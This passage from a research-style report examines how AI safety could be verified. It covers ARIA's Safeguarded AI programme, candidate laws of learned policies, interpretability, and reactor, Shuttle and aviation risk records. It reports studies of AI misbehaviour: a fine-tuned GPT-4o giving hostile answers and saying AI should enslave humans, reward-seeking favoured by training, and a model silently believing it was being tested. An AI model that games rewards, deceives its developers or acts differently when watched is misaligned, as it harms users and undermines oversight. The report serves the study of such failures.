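To show that a virus can't infect people, Ammann proposes a smaller calculation, which compares every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells and checks whether any pair would let the virus in. Each comparison involves only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Because the test is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

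Omohundro, commenting on the same post, denies that the 2023 proposal involved predicting which DNA is safe. The proposal assumed that a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. However, the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, includes the more ambitious check of whether DNA is safe. It also mentions a third kind of proof, that a machine can't make certain known pathogens.

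| What the proof would show | What the model must describe | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of harm is below a limit | How molecules cause disease | Any way of causing disease that biologists don't know about |
| No protein of the virus lets it into a human cell | Human surface proteins and how they interact with others | Toxins that don't enter cells, diseases of crops, unknown routes into a cell |
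| The machine can't make certain known pathogens | The machine and a list of pathogens | New pathogens |
| The machine makes only approved sequences | The machine, the list and possible ways of tampering | Mistakes by the board, misuse of approved DNA, other machines |

Ammann's test answers Dickson's point about simulating a whole body. If a virus codes for 30 proteins and human cells have 5,000 different surface proteins, there are 150,000 pairs to check, which is a large but finite job. But each check has to be sound. If the model wrongly cleared one pair in a million, and such errors were independent, about 14% of viruses with 30 proteins would have at least one wrongly cleared pair. A laboratory can test the model on known viruses, but those tests may provide no evidence about a virus that gets into cells in some new way. Ammann describes the test as one part of a larger system, with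 antibodies ready for possible threats, and says that building all of it is beyond current capabilities.

A machine that makes only DNA sequences on an approved list won't make a new pathogen. Nobody has to know how the pathogen would cause disease, so the proof contains no biology. Dickson doubts that buyers could tell whether their machine is the one in the proof, with no hidden changes. Ammann suggests using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to link the proof to a particular machine. Those are difficult engineering problems, but engineers can at least list the machine's parts.

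The board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and it could approve a harmful one. The list also makes the machine much less useful. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of only 50 DNA letters, so the board could approve only a tiny fraction of them, and researchers often want new ones. Screening sequences by predicted harm instead would allow new ones, but it would depend on the disputed biology.

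The approved list turns an open-ended problem into a closed one, because people can restrict what the machine does even though they can't predict everything that DNA might do. A home-care robot is harder to restrict in this way. A list of approved movements could include lifting an arm, but whether that is safe depends on who is leaning on it. Dalrymple and colleagues give household robots as an example, with a specification that no harm comes to people, but they only outline the world model.

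### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), was to use advanced AI to help people build a gatekeeper for other AI systems, and to demonstrate the approach in "at least one narrow domain". One part would develop the mathematical tools, a second would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply them.

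In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second part. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected. They would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway, so paying a special team to develop them had become much less valuable. The programme would instead build more powerful tools for a wider range of uses, including checking software and hardware.

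Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. If AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and information technology projects produce results faster than physical ones. AI would also enable more people to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

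Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) says that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. The second reason it gives for the change is that countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, as the original programme had hoped to persuade them to do. ARIA therefore now wants to make society more resilient.

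Cybersecurity is the first area of application. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the agency offered teams £2.5–3.5 million each to build verified defences, and another team £2–3 million to attack them with AI tools. There is a good precedent in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

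ARIA's stated reasons for the move concern the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyber defence and the politics of gatekeepers. ARIA doesn't say that physical environments proved impossible to model, so the move isn't evidence against guaranteed safe AI. ARIA hasn't given up on physical systems either. Its *Safeguarded AI* page still mentions balancing energy grids, and Ammann's thesis lists medical devices and robots in human environments among possible later applications. But a verified firewall won't settle the dispute with Hatfield-Dodds, who already supports using AI to write verified software.

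The thesis reports no demonstration in an open-ended domain. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after that. For scientific subjects such as epidemics, ecosystems and the economy, the thesis suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct, which is a much weaker requirement. An epidemic model can be consistent, counting each person once as healthy, infected or recovered, and still leave out how people stay at home when they hear about an outbreak.

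## Do learned policies obey laws that could serve as structural priors?

A home-care robot would be much easier to verify if its learned policy behaved according to general laws. Engineers know how motors behave in general, so they don't test a motor at every possible load. Similar knowledge about policies would let them use a few tests to predict behavior in many untested cases, even in surroundings that nobody can model.

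### What makes physics a strong prior

Engineers rely mainly on four properties of the physical world:

- *conservation*: energy can move or change form, but the total stays the same
- *symmetry*: an experiment gives the same result in another place, at another time or facing another way
- *locality*: an object responds only to what is happening where it is
- *continuity*: positions and speeds change gradually, without jumps

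These properties hold far outside the range in which people discovered them, and many unrelated experiments support them. In the 1920s, some radioactive nuclei seemed to lose more energy than the electrons they emitted carried away. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli kept the law and proposed in 1930 that an unknown particle was carrying off the rest of the energy. Physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

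We can judge a proposed law of learned policies by the same standards, asking how far outside its original range anyone has tested it and what evidence supports it besides the data that suggested it. It also has to cover rare failures, since a law about averages can be exactly right without covering them.

### Smoothness

The simplest candidate is continuity, in the form of a limit on how fast risk can change. Suppose a policy takes d numbers as input, each between 0 and 1, and that changing each of them by at most h changes the risk of failure by at most L × h. An engineer who measures the risk at one point then knows it to within ε for every input within ε/L of that point. Those inputs fill a cube with sides of 2ε/L, so covering all possible inputs takes about this many tests:

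(L/2ε)ᵈ

With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 1,000 tests for 3 inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. These tests establish the risk only to within 5 percentage points. Establishing it to within one in a million would take about 10¹⁷ tests for 3 inputs.

The rule of three doesn't have this problem, because it bounds only the average risk and works the same way for any number of inputs. The problem comes from wanting a guarantee for every input. The engineer also has to know L, and CLEVER's trouble with the staircase showed that estimates of the steepest slope from samples can be badly wrong.

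Physics helps so much because its laws let us ignore irrelevant inputs. A car's stopping distance depends on its speed and brakes, not its colour. If a policy's risk depended on only 3 known combinations of its 100 inputs, 1,000 tests would be enough again.

### Scaling laws

The best-tested regularities in AI are scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a widely used version in 2022:

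loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The *loss* measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The other letters are constants fitted to earlier models. The fitted value of α is about 0.34, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten shrinks the middle term to a little less than half its size.

Such curves have held far outside the range of the data they were fitted to. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. Theoretical support for the curves is weaker, because several theories lead to this shape and researchers don't agree on which is right. As a result, nobody knows in advance where a curve will stop holding.

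The larger problem for safety is that the loss is an average, so it can hide rare failures. If a model's loss is 2 and a new failure adds 10 to the loss on one token in a million, the average rises by 0.00001, which is too small to detect with any scaling law. Trends in particular abilities are also less reliable than trends in loss. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

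For reinforcement learning, *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) finds that the algorithm that does best with one amount of data need not do best in the long run, and that a line of research reached wrong conclusions by assuming otherwise. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. Across 13 models and 10 algorithms, it finds that the simplest component of the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights accounts for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. By extrapolating from a short early stretch of training, Cai and colleagues could also forecast the final change in the weights well enough to keep over 96% of the reasoning performance. This reduces the number of things to measure, but it again predicts average performance.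 A rare failure could easily come from the part of the change that the forecast leaves out.

### How training spreads traits

Another group of researchers wants laws for which habits a model picks up. They borrow from evolutionary biology, where the *Price equation* describes how selection changes a trait's frequency. In its simplest form:

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z)/w̄

Here z is 1 for replies that show the trait and 0 for the rest, w is the weight that training gives each reply, w̄ is the average weight, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if replies with the trait tend to get more weight. Suppose a tenth of a model's replies flatter the user, and training gives those replies a weight of 1.2 and the others 1. The covariance is 0.018 and the average weight is 1.02, so the share of flattering replies rises by about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%.

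*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation first on a small policy that stores a separate probability for each action, then on small language models. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, but a trait that happened to accompany quality also became more common, and the equation matched its rise very closely. The trait could neither rise nor fall when no action displayed it.

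The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds outside the tested range, but this also limits what it can predict. Using it requires measuring which replies earn rewards, and that measurement may not hold for future tasks. Nobody can measure the covariance of a trait they haven't thought of. In a neural network, the replies also share parameters, so training on one reply changes others, and a trait that appears in none of the training replies can still appear in use.

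*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, and the paper tests it on several training set-ups and models. It also makes a falsifiable prediction that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work everywhere, such as *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model works out what will score well and does that.

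If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind gets reinforced in 1% of the training, while reward-seeking can be reinforced in all of it. Similarly, in *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if the training is more varied. The boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line when its initial frequency and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales.

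Other work fits the idea that training mostly selects among tendencies the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can route problems to different strategies that the model saw in its earlier training data, and that choosing between these strategies sometimes matters more than improving them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how a tendency that starts out stronger can grow at the expense of the others. These results provide some independent support, but much of it comes from toy models, which share many of the same simplifications.

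### What a competent agent must know

A theorem holds wherever its premises hold, even in conditions where it hasn't been tested. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its policy must contain an approximate model of its environment, in the sense that someone could work out the environment's transition probabilities just by watching which actions the agent chooses.

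Suppose a door sticks on 30% of pushes, and we tell a robot to raise one arm and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it raised its left arm and the door sticks at most k times, or if it raised its right arm and the door sticks more than k times. A competent robot raises its right arm when k is 10 and its left arm when k is 50. It switches at around k = 30, so we can infer the probability that the door sticks from the switching point.

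Let P be a transition probability, n the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ its *failure rate*, the most by which it falls short of the best possible agent, as a fraction. The error in the recovered probability is then at most:

√[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For n = 101 and δ = 10%, the estimate of a probability of one half is accurate to within 7.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, the error can be 15 times the probability itself, so the agent may know practically nothing about it. Estimating that probability to within a tenth of its value would require an agent that can handle goals of about 2.2 million steps. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn rare transitions, which are the ones that matter most for safety.

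The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and never acts at random. The result may still hold when some assumptions are violated. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

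*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions for agents with a failure rate below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that is only half as good as the best can toss a coin at each choice and reveal nothing. The goals must also be about the true state of the world, because an agent can perform perfectly on goals about its observations alone without knowing what lies behind them.

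The theorem has two weaknesses as a prior for safety. First, it assumes that the policy is competent at all these goals, which is itself a claim about cases that nobody has tested. Second, it describes what a policy contains, not what it will do. A robot's policy could encode an excellent model of how people fall and still drop someone. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, but here it means only a set of transition probabilities. But Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract this model and use it to check plans, including in environments that they don't know how to model themselves.

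### Reading the mechanism

One could analyse a particular network instead of looking for a law that covers all policies. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to estimate how often a network will fail from its weights, without needing to observe a failure in a sample. Its researchers start from a *presumption of independence*, treating quantities as unrelated until they find a reason in the network's structure not to.

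Suppose a network issues a dangerous command only when two internal values are both high, and each is high for one input in 1,000. If the values are assumed to be independent, the estimated probability of the command is one in a million. If analysis of the weights then shows that both values depend mostly on the same input feature, the estimate rises toward one in 1,000. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation, which mixes parts of different inputs, is an early version of this approach.

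The method can deal with failures that no search has triggered, but someone has to define the failure first. The presumption is also a rule for reasoning, not a discovery about networks, and the voting programs show how it can fail when a connection goes unnoticed. The method is also far from working at scale. In early 2026 the Center published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, including some that its researchers couldn't yet explain.

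Interpretability researchers disagree about how regular the mechanisms inside neural networks are. Cammarata takes the optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that many researchers misread the classic examples when they thought networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space. Counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of them in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and only 2–4% remain mysterious. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

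If these findings hold up, networks are more locally readable than most people expected. But forecasting behaviour requires understanding many neurons at once. If a behaviour involves 50 neurons, each has a 3% chance of being one that nobody understands, and these gaps are independent, the chance that all 50 are understood is only about 22%.

Interpretability methods can also seem to reveal structure that isn't there. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a brain scan of a dead fish that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper reports that several popular methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with the same method's output for such a network.

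The large laboratories have become less ambitious about interpretability. Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks during 2025. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on safety work that can be useful within 6 to 18 months.

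Translating a model's activations into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the activations encoded a belief that the model was being tested but the output didn't mention it. But the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, and Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They are more like a runtime monitor than a law, because they can help catch a failure but don't establish which failures are possible.

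### Narrow training with broad effects

If learned policies obeyed something like locality, training a model on one subject would mostly affect that subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans, though the training examples contained no such opinions.

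A control experiment is equally strong evidence against continuity. Training on the same kind of insecure code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a class on computer security. A small change in the wording of the requests therefore changed the model's behaviour on almost every subject.

Later work suggests that the spread follows a pattern. Researchers at OpenAI found that the training strengthened an internal feature associated with villainous characters, and that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the damage. So the effect may still be local, if "near" means "in keeping with the same character" instead of "on the same subject". This would be a useful law if we could use it to predict how far an effect will spread, but we can't yet do that reliably. OpenAI has also shown that the effects of training on good traits, such as truthfulness, can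 spread broadly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced this in one open model but found much weaker effects in others, possibly because the training data weren't good enough for the newer models.

Behaviour can also change abruptly during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts from theory that agents should progress from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones, and confirms this in a small grid world, where the improvement came in sudden steps. A risk estimate made before a step could be badly wrong after it. But the theory predicted the order of the steps, so abrupt changes can still follow a law.

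Sometimes even the direction is unpredictable. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and had it assign its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The runs produced very different personas, including a Party loyalist, a lover of the universe and one that wrote hyphenated nonsense. This was a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward has no fixed target, so ordinary training should vary less. Even so, knowing the starting model and the prompts isn't always enough to forecast the result.

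### Building the structure in

Robot designers don't have to wait for a law, because they can impose one. Suppose that a robot arm's hand has an effective mass m of 4 kilograms, and that a simple circuit outside the policy never lets its energy of motion E exceed 2 joules. The hand's speed is then at most:

√(2E/m) = 1 metre per second

This holds whatever the policy has learned, provided that the circuit counts the energy that gravity adds when the arm falls.

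Designers can build symmetry into the network itself, so that turning the scene by any angle turns the policy's chosen movement by the same angle. A test at one angle then counts for all of them, which removes an input from the smoothness calculation. But the symmetry is useful only to the extent that it matches the real robot, whose joints may not turn all the way round and whose camera may see one side of the table better.

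Networks that predict motion can have conservation built in too. In 2019 Greydanus and colleagues had a network learn a single quantity H, the energy, from position q and momentum p, and calculated the motion from it:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

With these equations, the changes in H due to q and to p always cancel, so energy stays constant even if the network has learned the wrong H. Constant energy is the wrong assumption for a machine with friction.

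It is hard to find equivalents for an AI agent that writes text and uses software:

| Property | Robot arm | Agent that writes text and uses software |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | The arm can't gain more energy than its motors and gravity supply | A fixed budget limits what it can spend, but nothing similar limits the effects of its words |
| Symmetry | If the table turns, the right movement turns with it | A reworded request should usually get the same answer, but nobody can define every rewording |
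| Locality | Apart from gravity, only what touches the hand pushes it | One sentence in a long document can change the right action |
| Continuity | A slightly heavier cup needs slightly more force | One character can change which folder a command deletes |

The last two rows describe the task, not the policy. Designers can't simply impose smoothness on the words, because an agent that treated "delete the backup" and "don't delete the backup" almost alike would be smooth but useless. Symmetry under rewording is desirable, but Angell and colleagues' reworded requests showed that current models lack it. Training a model to make its tail easier to forecast also imposes a regularity, but only on the kinds of prompt used in training.

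Budgets and access permissions work better, because they limit the agent's tools instead of its policy. An agent with £100 in its account can't spend £1,000, however it reasons. Like the approved list for a DNA machine, these limits cover only the quantities somebody thought to restrict.

### Are there laws to find?

*Physics of RL* argues that a rigorous science of how models come to deceive their developers should begin with the "physics of RL dynamics", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Supporters of this view can point out that pressure and temperature obey simple laws even though nobody can follow each molecule in a gas, and that their subject is still young. Apollo Research hopes that measurements will let people test arguments about training that are currently only qualitative.

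The comparison with a gas is less useful for rare failures. Pressure is predictable because the differences between molecules cancel out, but a rare failure is an individual case that is lost in an average.

Others expect no general laws of open-ended behaviour, and they have good arguments. One rests on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The same limit applies to an agent that can write and run any program. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and engineers can choose agents and tasks that are easier to analyse.

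A more practical argument is that an agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent is not guaranteed to cope with long tasks in an environment whose workings nobody can learn. Any law of the agent's behaviour in such an environment would have to include its users, other agents and anything new they invent.

Some regularities, unlike the conservation of energy, can also disappear when people start to rely on them. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical patterns in an economy may break down once governments base policies on them, because people respond to the new policies. Similarly, if developers train models against a measured sign of reward-seeking, the models may stop showing that sign but continue to seek reward.

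The two sides could agree to test a law by using it to forecast a failure rate for a model and a kind of task that were not used to find the law. Researchers would publish the forecast before measuring the rate. The prediction about varied training is a good candidate, since researchers can hold computing power fixed, change the number of kinds of task and count how often reward-seeking appears. If several such forecasts came true, the law would begin to meet the standards of physics, at least for failures that people know how to count.

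## Are model-based guarantees better evidence than failure records?

Engineers have published forecasts of failure rates for complex machines since the 1970s. Some of those machines, including nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and airliners, have now run long enough that we can compare the forecasts with records of real failures.

### Core melts in nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers forecast accidents with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the chains of events that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results into a *core-damage frequency* per reactor-year. The first full assessment, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Manufacturers claim much lower rates for newer designs, about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for Areva's EPR and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Westinghouse's AP1000 (Raju, 2014,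 *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

The world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. At Areva's rate, we would expect about 0.01 accidents in that time. Raju counts eight damaged reactors, three of them at Fukushima.

Other analysts get different totals. Ha-Duong and Journé point out in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) that no authoritative public record exists, so analysts have to compile their own and decide whether a small melt counts and whether Fukushima was one accident or three. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on civil and military accidents, counts 11 core melts. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

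| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Raju, three accidents at Fukushima | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, one accident at Fukushima | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The highest rate is about four times the lowest. This difference hardly matters for a comparison with 7 × 10⁻⁷, but it is as large as the gap Benjamin and colleagues find between the record and the 1975 study.

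It also matters which reactors are pooled. Raju calculates a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the EPR is as safe as Areva claims, but no EPR had started running by 2012, so all the accidents happened to other designs. Raju responds by letting safety improve over time, and the claim still looks extremely unlikely. However, the calculation allows at most a 50-fold improvement since the earliest commercial reactors, while Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the average in the record. The assumption therefore rules out most of the claimed improvement before any data are considered. The record refutes the claim that reactors in general melt down once in a million years, but it is much weaker evidence about a new design.

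We can test the 1975 study more fairly, because it described reactors that were already running. American reactors account for roughly a quarter of the world's experience and have had one of the three large accidents. At the study's rate, we would expect them to have had about 0.2 such accidents, with about a 17% chance of at least one. So on the narrowest comparison, the forecast could have been right.

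Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, describe how specialists defend their forecasts. The specialists say that many risk assessments are meant to cover only normal operation, or only faults that start inside the plant, so critics are judging them against accidents outside their scope. They add that operators modify their reactors after each accident, so the next accident happens in a changed reactor. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers successfully price risks for people and companies that also learn from their mistakes. They find that the rate of events costing at least $20 million fell after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly level, at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year.

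Their data also show how incomplete a long record can be. Fukushima caused nearly 60% of all the damage from 174 events since 1946, so losses up to the end of 2010 were less than half of today's total. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a later summary with 216 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) give a 50% chance of another event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. They exclude new designs because too few are running. Their forecast uses a fitted tail, so it has the weaknesses of any extrapolation from observed extremes.

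Benjamin and colleagues looked at what caused the accidents as well as how many there were. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments kept the operators from seeing what was wrong, and at Chernobyl the operators took dangerous actions of a kind analysts didn't model. Without these two accidents, one remains in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted one in 20,000. Three accidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that the study's main problem was that it left out some causes.

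A model can list a cause of failure and still give it the wrong probability. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and a single tsunami, higher than the operator had assumed, disabled 12 of them. Raju notes that if each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 10⁻¹¹.

### Two losses in 135 Shuttle flights

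In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* accident, Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The Shuttle flew 135 times before its retirement in 2011, with two losses. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about 39% at the engineers' estimate and about one in a million at the managers'.

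This was a defeat for the managers, but they had hardly used a model. Feynman quotes a NASA document arguing that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Other analysts made more serious attempts:

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| 1982, engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, with more use of failure data | 1 in 35 |
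| 1995, partial risk assessment | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, partial risk assessment | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010, full risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Looking back, for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

*Estimates collected by Benjamin and colleagues. The record is 1 in 68.*

The full assessments agree well with the record, but analysts built them after both accidents, when they already knew what had gone wrong. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed model would have given at the time.

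Feynman's own estimate started from records of other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights with solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman lowered this to 1 in 50 for mature designs and thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100. These adjustments were guesses, but the starting figure included failures from every cause, whether or not anyone had listed it.

The Shuttle's own record was less useful. It had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident, which is compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. If the risk was about 1 in 12, NASA had a one-in-eight chance of completing all 24 flights without a loss. On several of them, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the boosters. Officials noted that the damage had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the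 seals weren't supposed to erode at all. The damaged seals were the best warning anyone had, but those flights counted as successes in a record of lost vehicles.

### The 10⁻⁹ rule in aviation

Aviation regulators require that any failure condition that could destroy an airliner have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) repeat one explanation for this number in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition can have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour before we would expect an accident in the fleet's lifetime.

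The record of one aircraft type is too short to confirm a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, and all the world's airliners fly less than 100 million hours a year. Airbus's flight-control computers, which use separately designed software, have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure where this diversity was present. That record is excellent evidence that the software is reliable, but it would look the same if the true rate were 10⁻⁸.

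A record can refute a bad claim much faster. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. According to Raju, it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times as often as predicted.

Since nobody can test software to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, developers of critical aircraft software follow guidelines such as DO-178B, which call for extensive review, testing and analysis. Littlewood and Rushby see this work as evidence that the software has no critical faults. If the chance of such a fault is 1 in 1,000, and faulty software would fail once in a million hours, the overall rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. They think experience supports such claims.

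Design review probably contributed to aviation's good record, but so did duplicate equipment, trained pilots and decades of accident investigation. Nobody has removed one of these from an airline to measure its effect. Experts from several certification authorities have doubted that careful development alone gives enough confidence, and recommended a simple or independently designed backup. The 10⁻⁹ rule applies only to failures that someone has classified as catastrophic. Boeing rated a failure of MCAS as "major", so a much weaker limit applied.

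### The claims that held

People hear about failed safety claims because of accidents. Suppose engineers estimate that each of 1,000 machines has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in service, and every estimate is correct. About one machine will fail. A researcher who studies only accidents will conclude that the engineers badly underestimated that machine's risk.

The claim about the 787's battery attracted attention because it failed. Benjamin and colleagues also chose their main cases from programmes with accidents or near misses, so their ratios of true to calculated risk are probably too high for engineering in general. The nuclear counts have less selection bias, because the reactor-years include every reactor that ran safely. But researchers still chose to study the nuclear industry, and people rarely write such papers about industries without disasters.

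Accidents missing from the record bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, ask whether the known accidents are a random sample of all those that occurred. For an unbiased comparison, researchers would have to collect safety claims before the machines went into service and follow all of them, including those where nothing notable happened.

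### Where records run out

The case for models is strongest where no failure record could exist, such as for a rocket's first flight or a reactor in an earthquake that hasn't happened. A record's main advantage is that it includes failures from causes nobody listed. For example, the Chernobyl accident is in the record whether or not anyone had modelled what the operators did.

But that advantage depends on having enough relevant experience. India's reactors had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident when Raju examined claims that this showed an "impeccable" record. Even if the true rate were one major accident in 1,000 reactor-years, which would be terrible, India would still have had a 67% chance of having none in that time.

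A longer failure record may not be better evidence if conditions have changed. To comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's external tank. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the estimated risk to the crew rose by about 80%. The earlier flights contained no information about the new foam. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights and later fell in steps, mainly after the accidents, when people knew what to fix.

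Model-based guarantees and failure records are both poor evidence about new launch vehicles. Across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long term. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments usually miss this higher early failure rate because they describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already removed.

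Benjamin and colleagues suggest using the records of earlier programmes to correct the model of a new one. If true risks in similar programmes were about five times the calculated risks, and the new model gives 1 in 1,000, the engineer should plan for 1 in 200. This is a crude way to estimate the allowance that Ord and colleagues recommend making for flawed arguments. The right multiplier depends on which earlier programmes are used for comparison. It was about 10 for the Soyuz family of rockets and 3 for Atlas, but close to 1 for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket.

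### A tested channel and a verified one

Littlewood and Rushby offer a more exact rule for a system with two *channels*, either of which can make it safe. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. Its main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is perfect, so it was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone could plausibly argue it has no design faults.

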